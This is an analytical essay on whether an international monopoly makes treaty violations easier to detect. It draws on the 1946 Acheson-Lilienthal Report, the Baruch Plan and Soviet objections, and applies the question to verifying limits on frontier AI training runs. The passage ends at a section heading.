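# Whether an International Monopoly Makes Violations Easier to Detect: Atomic Energy and Frontier AI

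## What inspectors must prove under a ban and under a permit

An international monopoly over a technology reserves some activity for an international body and forbids it to states and companies. American officials and scientists drew up such a plan for atomic energy in 1946, and since 2023 several writers have proposed something similar for training the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Part of the case for both is that a monopoly would be comparatively simple to police. Why would reserving an activity for one body make it easier to police?

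*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the American plan of 1946, reasons that violations are easier to police if no state may run a uranium plant. If states may run such plants for peaceful purposes, an inspector who visits one has to work out what it is for, and the owner will have an answer ready. Under a ban, the plant itself is the violation, so the inspector has nothing more to work out. This reasoning is at least plausible, but policing involves several tasks. A ban makes it much easier to judge a plant that inspectors have found, but it may make another task harder.

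### Why the peaceful and the dangerous look alike

Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the kind of atom that bombs and most power reactors depend on. Enrichment raises that share, now mostly by spinning a gaseous uranium compound in long chains of centrifuges. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while bomb designers want about 90 per cent. The same machines can do both, so a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can, with time and some replumbing, enrich it for bombs.

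Plutonium, the other bomb material, hardly occurs in nature. It forms in a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons, and a chemical plant can then separate it from the used fuel. It can be used in bombs or as reactor fuel, so a state that makes it can always claim to want it for electricity.

The counterpart in artificial intelligence is the frontier training run. During training, thousands of specialised chips adjust the billions of numbers inside a model, over weeks or months, until it does well on a vast stock of examples and exercises. Developers measure a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. A run belongs to the frontier when it is at or near the largest scale or the highest capability of the day, so one that counted two years ago may be routine now. The resulting model is general-purpose, and one that can find security holes in code for a bank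 can also find them for a thief. The chips are general-purpose too, since a data centre that has trained a model can then run it for customers, which is called inference.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call the two ways of regulating that uranium plant a rule and a standard. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and an order to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished them by timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, and an adjudicator settles the content of a standard afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write, because lawmakers have to think through the cases in advance, while a standard takes more work to follow and apply, because drivers have to predict what a court would call reasonable and courts have to decide it. Where people can easily find out what a rule requires, Kaplow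 argued, their conduct is more likely to match it. But a rule can fit unusual cases badly. The speed limit forbids a harmless 60 on an empty road and allows a reckless 45 in fog.

In arms control, rules and standards differ most usefully in the evidence needed to prove a breach. A state breaks a bright-line rule by an observable act, whatever its reason. Whether it has breached a standard depends on a judgement about something like purpose, safety or good faith. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) set a bright-line rule, because it barred the United States and the Soviet Union from keeping any land-based missile of that class. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) that verification is substantially easier when the mere existence of a weapon, rather than the number of them,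 breaks the treaty. It still advised negotiators to think about limits rather than bans. The treaty against biological weapons applies a standard at its most sensitive point. It allows defensive work but not offensive work, and Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, called the boundary between the two murky.

Inspectors need to be able to see when a rule is broken, and settling the rule in advance doesn't guarantee that. Kaplow separated when a law gets its content from how complicated the law is, and whether anyone can observe a breach is a third question. A cap of, say, 10^26 operations on national training runs is about as precise as a rule can be, but nobody can count operations from outside a data centre.

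An international monopoly draws a clear line, but it has the usual drawbacks of rules. It forbids peaceful fuel plants along with bomb plants, and harmless AI models along with harmful ones. It may also allow something dangerous that falls just short of the line.

### Four steps from a rumour to a response

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties are complying with an agreement. Verification and what follows the judgement involve four steps, and each can fail while the others succeed. A long windowless hall in open country, with its own power line and a great deal of cooling equipment, can serve as an example.

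Satellites can help inspectors find a hall they did not know existed, but UNIDIR warned that they are poor at spotting underground sites or small-scale work inside large building complexes, and that states can hide illicit activity among legal activity. For artificial intelligence, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the likely sources of evidence: documents from the firms that supply data centres, satellite and infrared images, news reports and social media posts, and inspections of suspect sites.

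Identifying means learning what goes on in the hall, which could hold centrifuges, computers or ordinary goods. Inspectors who get inside a nuclear site can take samples, because processing uranium leaves physical traces. Computing leaves much less to sample. An operator might also blur the difference between training and inference, or split one large run across several harmless-looking sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes both evasions as serious obstacles. An inspector may therefore find the building, and even count the chips, without knowing whether any forbidden training took place there.

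Deciding means judging whether the activity breaks the rule. UNIDIR says a compliance process must at this stage separate genuine allegations from misleading or politically motivated ones, minor breaches from substantial ones, and accidents from deliberate acts. UNIDIR also notes that some disputes come from honest disagreement about what the treaty means.

Even a perfect inspectorate can't respond to a violation on behalf of other states. Fred Iklé, the American strategist in Roberts's title, had already worked on this problem at the RAND Corporation. His study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) examined the likelihood that a government will cheat despite the risk of detection unless it fears consequences worse than its gains. A bright line may help other states respond by leaving less to argue about, but it does not give them the will to act.

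### What a ban changes

The direct effect of a ban is to make it easier to decide whether what inspectors have found is a violation. Under a permit, an inspector may find that an enrichment plant's books show less uranium leaving than entering. The missing uranium may have gone to a weapons workshop, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or a scale may be off, or a clerk may have copied a figure wrongly. Because the plant is lawful, the inspector has to rule out the innocent explanations one at a time. Under a ban, running the plant is itself a violation, whatever reason the owner gives.

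Inspections under a ban require some judgement. A few centrifuges in a university basement are a breach, but governments will still want to know whether they are part of a bomb programme or the work of a foolish professor. A state that can no longer claim a peaceful purpose also has a strong reason to deny that its hall is an enrichment plant. Disputes therefore tend to shift to what the hall is, and identifying it correctly matters more under a ban than it did before.

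A permit system can have part of this advantage. UNIDIR described how treaties that cap the number of weapons may require a unique tag on each lawful one. Any untagged weapon is then a violation, so inspectors need only check the weapons they come across for tags, without counting the whole stock. A duty to declare every plant works the same way, because an undeclared plant breaks the rules even where declared plants are legal. If so, a ban adds an advantage only at declared sites, where inspectors under a permit must judge what the owner does with lawful equipment.

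A ban affects the detection of violations indirectly, and could make it easier or harder. It helps by removing legal activity that could hide a violation. If no state may enrich uranium, a shipment of centrifuge parts or a job advertisement for an enrichment engineer is a clue, whereas either means little when many states enrich legally. How much this helps depends on what else stays legal. The 1946 plan extended control to uranium mines, and uranium has few other uses. A ban on frontier training that left ordinary data centres alone would leave a great many legal sites among which a violator could hide, using the same chips and drawing the same kind of power.

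However, a ban can deprive inspectors of access. Permitted plants give them a continuing reason to be in the country, where they learn who the engineers are, where the parts come from and how much material moves. UNIDIR considered the ability to notice things they were not briefed to expect an advantage of human inspectors over instruments. If the plants close, the visits may stop too, and a hidden plant may go undetected for longer. A monopoly can make up for some of this. Under the 1946 plan, the agency's own staff would have run mines and plants in many countries, learning about each country as they worked. A joint body that did all its work on one campus would learn very little about anywhere else.

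### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a treaty permits 100 plants and 2 of them cheat. An audit flags 80% of cheating plants and mistakenly flags 5% of honest ones. On average, it flags 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 cheating plants and 98 × 0.05 = 4.9 honest ones, so about a quarter of the flagged plants (1.6 of 6.5) are cheating.

That is a poor result from a fairly good audit, and it happens because cheating is rare. If 20 of the 100 plants cheated, the same audit would flag 16 cheats and 4 honest plants, so four flags in five would be right. A flag is therefore less likely to be right when a treaty prevents more cheating.

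Inspectors could reduce false alarms by auditing the flagged plants again. If the second audit's errors are independent of the first's, about 1.3 cheating plants and 0.2 honest ones fail both, and about 84% of the remaining flags are correct. But the second audit also clears some cheating plants that the first one caught, and the errors are probably not independent, because an honest plant with leaky pipes or careless bookkeeping is likely to fail both audits for the same reason.

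Now suppose that a ban closes all 100 plants and the same 2 states cheat anyway by building hidden ones. Any plant that inspectors find and correctly identify is a violation, so they accuse no honest plant. How well they detect cheating then depends on the share of hidden plants they find.

| Regime | Cheats caught | Cheats missed | Honest plants accused | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
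| Permit, one audit | 1.6 | 0.4 | 4.9 | about 25% |
| Permit, flagged plants audited twice | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | about 84% |
| Ban, inspectors find 80% of hidden plants | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 | all |
| Ban, inspectors find 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | all |
| Ban, inspectors find 20% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 | all |

The ban catches as many cheats as the single audit only if inspectors find at least four out of five hidden plants. If they find a smaller share, the ban leads to clearer but fewer accusations.

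The table makes the permit look better than it is by leaving out the state that keeps one honest declared plant and a second, secret one, which no audit of declared plants will catch. It also makes the ban look better than it is, because the column of zeros assumes that inspectors never mistake a cold store for an enrichment plant. UNIDIR noted that monitoring technology produces false alarms of its own unless somebody screens the data. A visit should usually settle a nuclear case, since the question is what the building contains, but a visit to a data centre may settle nothing.

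The number of cheats would not stay at 2 under a ban, either. Some governments that would have skimmed a little material from a lawful plant would not dare to build a secret one. Others that would have been content with a permit might build a secret plant because the ban took away the lawful one.

How much weight each column deserves depends on the consequences of a mistake. If three alarms in four are false, governments will learn to wait for more evidence, which gives a cheat more time. If one missed plant means a bomb, an inspectorate that raises no false alarms but finds few plants may be worse than one that raises many and misses fewer. UNIDIR held that the required certainty of detection depends on how dangerous a breach would be, and that detection must come early enough for the other parties to respond. A ban helps with timing because inspectors may raise the alarm when a state starts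 to build a plant, before there is any material to misuse.

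## The 1946 argument for international ownership

Five consultants to the State Department worked out the American plan in less than eight weeks. In January 1946 James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, set up a committee on atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and on 23 January the committee appointed a board to do the detailed work. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that had supplied electricity to the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme. Chester Barnard came from a telephone company, Charles Thomas from the chemical firm Monsanto and Harry Winne from General Electric. The fifth member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. He was the key author, according to Nuclear Policy 101's lecture notes, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021).

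The board visited Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project had enriched uranium. It met almost continuously from 25 February and signed its report on 16 March. The State Department published it on 28 March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). The consultants had expected only to list options with their strengths and weaknesses, but arrived at a plan, which they offered as a starting point. That June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an altered version to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union opposed it.

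### Why the consultants gave up on inspection alone

The consultants began with the scheme most people had in mind at the time, in which states would promise not to make bombs, keep their own mines and reactors, and let in international inspectors. They concluded unanimously that it offered no prospect of security, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives their reasons at length.

Some of the reasons are technical. Most of the steps from ore to weapon are also steps in peaceful work, so inspectors would have to watch every step. They would need to know each plant as well as its operators did. They would also need to keep up with a young science, because they could not look for a device that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and an operator who had discovered such a principle would be unlikely to tell them.

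The consultants gave more weight to the human difficulties. They cited an estimate, without explaining its source, that guarding one nationally run diffusion plant, a type of enrichment plant, would take 300 inspectors. These inspectors would check accounts and instruments, question staff of any rank, and keep track of where scientists and probably even students were working. The consultants expected that trade secrets would leak and that officials would bribe or threaten inspectors, or be accused of it. They thought Americans would dislike this as much as anyone else, and they doubted that good scientists would take the job. Elsewhere in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they suggested that purely negative police work would attract the sort of man who had joined the Prohibition squads.

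*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that a rule against using lawful reactors for bombs would itself encourage states to evade it, mainly because of rivalry between them. Suppose two hostile states sign a treaty containing this rule and keep their reactors, and neither plans to build a bomb. Each knows that the other could turn its reactors to military use and that an atomic attack might come without warning. Each therefore has a reason to do a little secret work as insurance, and any rumour of such work gives the other a stronger reason. Ore creates the same problem, because rich deposits lie in relatively few places and states will compete for them, perhaps more fiercely than for oil.

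The argument from rivalry depends on the technical argument more than the consultants acknowledged. If inspectors could reliably catch a diversion, neither state would have much to fear from the other's reactors, and both would have less reason for secret insurance. The consultants answered that no amount of ingenuity could cope with the pressure that rivalry would put on inspectors. But in 1946 no treaty had yet put international inspectors into an atomic plant, so they were guessing. They still called inspection a vital part of any system, and looked for an arrangement that would give inspectors fewer and simpler things to check.

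### The mine and the reactor

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium, run the dangerous plants itself and license states to do the safe work.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* first illustrates the argument with a uranium mine. If every state may mine uranium for peaceful use, an inspector at a mine cannot tell from the ore whether it is going to a power station or to a bomb, so he has to follow it through every later stage. If only the Authority may mine uranium, a mine that anyone else opens is what the report calls a "red light", and nobody has to wait for evidence of where the ore is going.

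The argument for international ownership was strongest for uranium mines. Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so no one could make a bomb without it, however much they knew. As far as the experts knew, it occurred in high concentrations only under special geological conditions, and it had few commercial uses, so the Authority would have a limited area to watch. Its geologists would survey the world continuously and should know better than any police force where an illicit mine could be. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, traces this focus on uranium to Oppenheimer's belief that control had to rest on something other than secrecy.

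The geology proved less favorable to international ownership than its advocates had hoped. A 1972 study for the U.S. Congress noted that prospectors had since found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946. Some of Baruch's own advisers had objected much earlier. Searls, a mining engineer, doubted that anyone could manage all the sources, and Hancock pointed out that some countries might produce uranium as a by-product of other mining and would refuse to hand over those mines. By-products also make mining a less clear sign of a violation. A state that mines ore for its vanadium may end up with uranium even if it doesn't want any, and an inspector must then ask again what the state intends to do with the uranium.

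The consultants' second example was a reactor that makes plutonium, which they called a pile. They first imagined a treaty that let states run piles for heat and power but forbade them to put the plutonium in bombs, and concluded that no inspection system could give reasonable security against diversion. If instead only the Authority may build piles, building or running one is enough to justify preventive action, whatever its purpose, and so is what the consultants called "any move in that direction". Interference with one of the Authority's own plants would be at least as clear a sign.

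The phrase about any move is less precise than the rest. A half-built reactor is clearly a move towards a reactor, but an order for pure graphite, which some reactors need, is one only if the buyer intends to build a reactor. The reactor example also depends on the mine example. A mine has to be where the ore is, but a reactor can go almost anywhere, and under the plan the main obstacle to a violator was the Authority's control of uranium. The consultants contemplated no systematic or large-scale inspection apart from the control of raw materials.

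Much of the 1946 case for international ownership rests on a comparison between two tasks. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that it is far easier to discover a mine that should not exist than to work out whether a lawful mine is breaking its terms. A ban on mining outside the Authority mainly helps by removing the need for the second task. To find hidden mines, the plan relied mainly on the Authority's surveys.

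*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also argued that a state could camouflage one site or put it somewhere remote, but that a secret programme running from mine to bomb would need so many large and unusual undertakings that the whole effort should be impossible to hide. An earlier chapter was more cautious, declining to claim that such an effort could not be concealed and saying only that the danger could be reduced. Two members of Acheson's committee, Harvard president James Conant and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the draft played down the need for inspection too much. Lilienthal readily made changes, but the tone on inspection stayed negative, according to the study for the U.S. Congress.

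### Three separate arguments

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gave three reasons for international ownership, often without separating them clearly. Ownership removes rivalry, because states can't lawfully compete for what none of them may have. It makes violations unambiguous. It also keeps the agency competent, because people who design and run reactors will recognise a new route to a bomb sooner than people who only police them. For example, the enrichment plants of 1946 were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but the report warned that no law of nature required this. An agency that only policed plants might miss a shift to smaller ones that used less power.

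The argument about unambiguous violations can stand without the other two. If a treaty banned plutonium reactors everywhere and created no agency to run any, rivalry might go on much as before, with each state keeping engineers and blueprints ready, and the inspectors might be mediocre. Any reactor they found would still be a violation. Violations are clear because states are forbidden to run reactors, whether or not an international agency runs them instead.

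The consultants considered a complete ban and rejected it for reasons that had little to do with how easy it would make violations to detect. They thought that enforcing one with a worldwide army of inspectors would exhaust everybody and provide no security. They did not believe that policing could eliminate curiosity, and they wanted the benefits of atomic energy, partly because a growing enterprise would attract better staff than a police force. So the agency's own mines and reactors served mainly to preserve the benefits and the expertise, and the ban on everyone else's made violations easy to recognize.

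An agency does not need a monopoly to be competent either, since it could learn a good deal by running a few reactors while states ran their own. The consultants also did not fully trust their own claim to have removed rivalry. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommends spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries in a strategic balance, so that no state would gain an advantage by seizing those on its soil. That precaution makes sense only if a good deal of rivalry remains.

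Over time, though, a rule becomes less clear if inspectors don't keep up their technical knowledge. A ban on enrichment plants is clear only to inspectors who can recognize one. After a decade of new designs, inspectors from an agency that builds nothing might fail to identify a new plant.

### What counted as dangerous

A monopoly over everything atomic would have given a simpler rule still. The consultants thought that it would be hard to live under, and would breed the same irritation and deceit as a system of inspection, if to a lesser degree. They therefore had to choose which activities to reserve. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* they called an activity dangerous if it offered a solution, either as built or after "subtle alterations", to one of three problems of making atomic weapons:

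1. getting the raw materials;
2. producing plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality and in sufficient quantity;
3. using these materials to make weapons.

Under the 1946 argument, an activity was dangerous if it solved even one of the problems of making a bomb. A uranium mine was therefore dangerous even though its owner would still need a reactor or an enrichment plant, and then a weapons factory. The test was what an installation could do, regardless of its owner's intentions. Likewise, safe activities were those that physically could not contribute to a bomb, even with little supervision.

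Several of the safe activities relied on denaturing. Denaturing an explosive material means mixing in another isotope, a chemically identical kind of atom, so that the material still works in a reactor but does not readily work in a bomb.

| Activity | Class in 1946 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers for science, medicine and industry | Safe | No security reason to limit them |
| Small research reactors with denatured fuel | Safe | Too little material, of the wrong quality |
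| Power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts with denatured fuel | Safe, but "more marginal" | Diversion would be slow and conspicuous |
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Provides the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | Produces bomb material |
| Reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Dangerous | Produce bomb material |
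| Research and development on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Helps to turn the material into a weapon |

The safe reactors would run on material from the dangerous ones. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt generated in safe reactors would require about one kilowatt in dangerous ones, so if atomic power grew large, the Authority would produce roughly half of it.

A bright-line rule is hard to apply to research on explosives. An inspector can see a mine or a reactor, but weapons research may begin with a few physicists and a blackboard. Whether they are breaking the rule can depend on the purpose of their calculations, which the consultants hoped inspectors would not have to judge.

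### Where judgement comes back

The consultants exempted installations whose stock or output was small compared with what a bomb needs, and left the threshold to be set later. Research reactors would stay below a prescribed power level, and the consultants saw no real danger even in a dozen or more of them in one country. Whether that is right depends on the power level. Nuclear Policy 101 gives the example of a research reactor that might take a decade or more to make enough plutonium for a bomb. Twelve reactors that each took ten years would together make enough in ten months. The consultants presumably had much weaker reactors in mind, but a limit on each reactor does not limit a country's total output, so somebody has to decide how many individually safe reactors would be dangerous together.

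Time magazine called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the plan, because the Authority could hand out fuel freely only if the fuel was harmless. On 9 April, twelve days after the plan was published, the State Department (1946) released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, that explained the limits of denaturing. Removing the denaturant takes a separation plant like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. The scientists estimated that building one and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take between one and three years. But they thought it unwise to count on as much as a year without reasonable assurance that no such plant already existed.

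Denatured fuel is safe in national hands only if nobody has a secret separation plant, so the safety of the permitted reactors depends on finding any such plants.

Denaturing has since worked better for uranium than for plutonium. Denatured plutonium contains a lot of plutonium-240 and plutonium-242, which make a crude bomb liable to go off too early. According to Nuclear Policy 101, weapon designers had ideas for solving this problem before the first atomic test in 1945 and proved them in tests later that decade. Low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of today's power stations, is denatured uranium in the 1946 sense, and it needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. The study for the U.S. Congress described the whole principle of denaturing as undemonstrated after 25 years, which seems a fair assessment for plutonium but too harsh for uranium.

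The large power reactors needed what the consultants called a minimum of reasonable supervision, to make sure that operators did not replace inert parts with uranium or thorium, which would turn into new bomb material as the reactor ran. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the Authority review the designs, perhaps insist on iron or lead parts that nobody could remove, and send its engineers at frequent intervals. The Authority would also lease out the fuel, and its ownership of the fuel would give the engineers a right of access. The engineers would be checking whether the owner of a lawful reactor was misusing it, a task the consultants had judged hopeless for reactors that make plutonium. It would be easier here because the design limits what the owner can do and the engineers would also bring useful advice. But they would still have to use their judgement and could be wrong.

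The consultants warned in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed", and they never claimed it was sharp. New discoveries could move it in either direction, so the Authority's charter would need a procedure for moving it. The consultants left open whether governments, the Security Council or the Authority would make each decision. They also asked, without answering, how to take a safe activity back from a state if a discovery made it dangerous. By then the state might have power stations, engineers and customers, and so a strong reason to play down the discovery.

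Deciding where the line goes still takes judgement, but of a better sort than the consultants wanted to escape. Experts can decide in advance, as with Kaplow's rules, whether a type of reactor is dangerous, and their decision applies to every reactor of that type. An inspector who suspects an owner of cheating has to decide later, about a particular government that will deny it. The plan removes the need for many such accusations, but some would remain at the licensed reactors and at places the Authority had no right to enter. For those places, the consultants suggested that the Authority take a prima facie case (enough evidence to justify a closer look) to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the state to open the site. The judges would have to weigh whether the suspicion was strong enough, so the Authority would not have a clear warning signal there.

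### How much warning to expect

The consultants required any plan to give danger signals early enough for other states to act, alone or together. The timing of the signals would depend on what the violator did.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that a state that seized the Authority's plants on its own territory would need a year or more to make enough weapons to influence the outcome of a war. To divert the fuel of one licensed power reactor, a state would have to shut the reactor down, clean the fuel of radioactive waste, remove the denaturant and set up weapons plants. According to the report, it might have a small number of bombs after about two or three years.

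Lilienthal's board of consultants did not estimate how long a secret programme starting from a mine would take, but they were sure that even a state that knew the theory would need many years to make weapons. In its covering letter, Acheson's committee seriously doubted that any country besides Britain and Canada could do so within five years. The Soviet Union, which had resumed its nuclear research in 1944, exploded its first device in 1949.

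Some of these periods may overstate how much warning other states would get. Everyone would notice a seizure at once, so other states would have the whole year to respond. A secret programme gives warning only once somebody discovers it, which could be shortly before the first bomb. The two or three years for a licensed reactor assume that the state has not already built a separation plant in secret. If it has, the scientists' statement of 9 April suggests that it could produce bombs in quantity after only some months.

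The consultants did not expect a United Nations guard on the plants to be more than a token. If one state seized the plants on its soil, other states could take over similar plants on theirs, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says the United States would have time to "prepare for atomic warfare". A clear signal could therefore start the arms race that the consultants hoped to prevent, though the main rivals would at least start at about the same time.

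## Objections at the United Nations, 1946 to 1949

The consultants had offered other states little beyond time to arm after a violation. Bernard Baruch wanted violators punished. On 14 June 1946 he presented the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the eleven Security Council members and Canada.

*The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of Baruch's speech, keeps the argument about clear violations, but his unambiguous danger signal was "visible operation" by anyone other than the Authority. The word "visible" limits the claim a good deal, since an operation that nobody sees gives no signal.

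### Baruch's five offences

Baruch asked governments to agree in advance on penalties for five acts, and to make the penalties as immediate and certain as possible. Some of the acts are much easier to prove than others.

| Act | What an accuser has to show | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb | That the state has or used a bomb | Bright line, though possession is hard to see |
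| Illegally possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb | The quality of the material | Bright line, once experts have settled what is suitable |
| Seizing property that the Authority owns or licenses | That the state has taken it | Bright line |
| Wilfully interfering with the Authority's activities | That the obstruction was deliberate | Standard |
| Creating or running a dangerous project without a licence, or contrary to one | That the project exists, or that its operator broke the terms | Bright line without a licence; otherwise it depends on the terms |

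Wilful interference is more awkward to establish than the other offences because it depends on what the government intended. If a government keeps an inspector at the airport for three days because his papers are out of order, a clerk may have been slow, or a ministry may have needed the time to empty a building. The inspector has to judge which, and the consultants had hoped to spare him that. A state with a secret plant is also more likely to delay a visitor than to seize a reactor, so interference may well be the first offence that anybody notices.

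Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could impose penalties only if all five great powers agreed. Baruch wanted an exception for the atomic energy agreement, so that no veto could protect a state that broke it. He feared delay, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Giving up a veto is less risky when there are clear rules about what counts as a violation. A majority has little room to invent a charge if it can convict a state only of something that everyone can see, such as running an enrichment plant, but a verdict of wilful interference depends partly on what the majority thinks of that state. A covering letter in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) records that its drafters could not agree on a clause denying any "wilful violator" protection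 "by veto or otherwise".

### National mines return

The consultants' clearest example had been the uranium mine, but Baruch's team gave up much of the plan for international ownership of mines before the talks began. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the U.S. Congress, describes how mining companies lobbied Baruch against such ownership. One executive warned him that it would upset wages and create tremendous management difficulties. Baruch told the consultants and Acheson's committee that he preferred some form of licensing for private mines, and suggested that the Authority have "dominion" over raw materials, a word vague enough to cover several arrangements. A later American memorandum proposed that the Authority own all the uranium produced but leave mining in national hands, subject to the Authority's controls.

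The Commission's majority agreed with him in its first report, of 31 December 1946, which did not require the agency to own mines or ore in the ground. The majority thought inspectors could prevent diversion from a declared mine if they had guards, unrestricted access, and the means to weigh and analyse the ore themselves. They proposed much the same for refineries, with a right to shut the plant down for cleaning and stocktaking.

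This changes the argument considerably, because a uranium mine is no longer a violation in itself. Inspectors must again weigh ore at the mine to check whether a lawful owner is cheating. Only an unlicensed mine would still be a clear breach, as it would be under any rule requiring mines to be declared.

The majority insisted that an international agency manage enrichment plants and the chemical plants that extract plutonium, partly because of a measurement problem. Inspectors check such a plant with a material balance, which compares what went in with what came out and what is left inside. The UN Atomic Energy Commission found that nobody could yet rely on this method at either kind of plant. If a hypothetical plant handles 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235 a year and can account for it only to within 2 per cent, 20 kilograms could be stolen each year without inspectors detecting it from the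 accounts. If the agency's own staff run the plant, the agency at least knows who is handling the material.

That argument would weaken as measurement improved. The majority anticipated this and said the danger of these plants would require international management even if the balance became much more accurate. For small research reactors, they considered licences and periodic inspection enough unless the total fuel or possible output in an area became militarily significant. That condition addresses the problem of several small reactors in one country, which the consultants had largely neglected.

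### Searching for secret plants

International management does not help find a plant that a state has hidden. The majority accepted this, and their first report asked for wide search powers. The agency would be able to survey the ground on foot and from the air, governments would have to send it reports, and it would compare all the information to work out where a secret plant might be.

How well this would work depended on the type of plant:

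- Mines, reactors, enrichment plants and plutonium extraction plants have distinguishing features that would make them easier to find.
- Refineries and other chemical and metallurgical plants would be harder to find.
- The manufacture of the bomb itself was "almost impossible" to detect, so the agency had to stop anyone from accumulating the material.

The last finding supports the 1946 plan in one respect. If nobody can find a bomb workshop, it makes sense to set the limit much earlier, at a stage where a violator needs a large and unusual building, although the agency still has to search for that building.

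In the second report (September 1947), the majority worked out how the searches would operate. Wu counts 21 proposals on inspections and surveys, six of them about secret activities. For some searches, inspectors would need special consent or a warrant from a national or international court, which would require reasonable cause. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) lists separate rules for routine aerial surveys, spot surveys and flights prompted by suspicion. It also states that military reservations were not exempt.

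Under the majority plan, a foreign official with the right authorization could enter an army base. The majority argued that their plan would need much less inspection than a system that relied on inspection alone. That is probably true of declared plants, many of which the agency would run itself, but much less obviously true of hidden ones. Flying over a country the size of the Soviet Union takes as long whether or not the agency owns a reactor there, although the agency's geologists would at least know where to look for ore. One of the Commission's committees wrote that the technical facts made secret plants much easier to find, but that politics mattered more here than in most other parts of the problem.

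### The Soviet case

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, presented a different plan on 19 June 1946. States would first sign a convention banning the production, storage and use of atomic weapons. They would destroy their existing bombs within three months and pass laws to punish violators within six. Meanwhile, a committee would study how to ensure compliance. Joseph Nogee thought this was not a plan and that the Soviet Union was being deliberately vague about control, according to his 1961 book on Soviet policy, which Wu quotes.

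Gromyko later explained his reasons at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He argued that control is a means of enforcing a ban, so it makes no sense to agree on control before agreeing on the ban. His opponents replied that a state might break the ban and build bombs. Gromyko answered that any treaty can be broken, and that governments sign treaties anyway.

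This is a fair point about treaties in general, but it applies poorly to this one. The Soviet ban is also a bright-line rule, but it prohibits the step that the Commission had found almost impossible to detect.

Gromyko had a stronger case on timing. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the whole system of control was working. Gromyko complained that Baruch had a detailed programme for inspecting sources of raw material but gave no date for inspecting plants that produced nuclear fuel. Surveyors might therefore be looking for uranium in Siberia while the United States, the only country known to have an atomic arsenal, went on producing material for bombs. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed inspecting all fuel plants as soon as a convention took effect. According to Gromyko, it then accepted amendments to set up the control agency first and to inspect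 mines and plants from the same date, but the Americans would not discuss dates.

The Americans also worried about timing. Vannevar Bush, a scientist on Acheson's committee, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. If the United States gave up the bomb first, he argued, the Soviet Union would have the military advantage. Each government wanted the other's strength inspected or dismantled before its own, and a clear definition of a violation does not help settle that dispute.

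The Soviet government objected more strongly to international ownership. Gromyko called the idea "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said it would lead the agency to interfere in the internal affairs of states. He described the proposed Authority as an international trust under American control, in which American companies would do as they liked. This was propaganda, but the fear behind it had some basis. Ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for each of the first two reports, and only the Soviet Union and Poland withheld support. The General Assembly approved the majority plan in the autumn of 1948 by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. An agency with similar politics would decide where to build reactors, and under Baruch's proposal no country could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules.

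The majority tried to address this fear in their second report, which said the agency would own materials and plants as a trustee for all the signatories, under strict treaty limits. The treaty would also set the principles for distributing plants and stockpiles among countries, because the majority thought the matter too important for the agency to decide. The Soviet Union voted against the report.

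The Soviet Union had another reason to oppose searches. The historian Adam Ulam, whom Wu also quotes, argued that Western ignorance of the country's condition was one of its best diplomatic assets. It was rebuilding after the Second World War, and an aerial survey that found no secret reactor might still reveal how weak it was. A state can therefore have a strong reason to keep inspectors out even when it isn't breaking the rules, which makes a refusal harder to interpret.

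### The counter-proposal of June 1947

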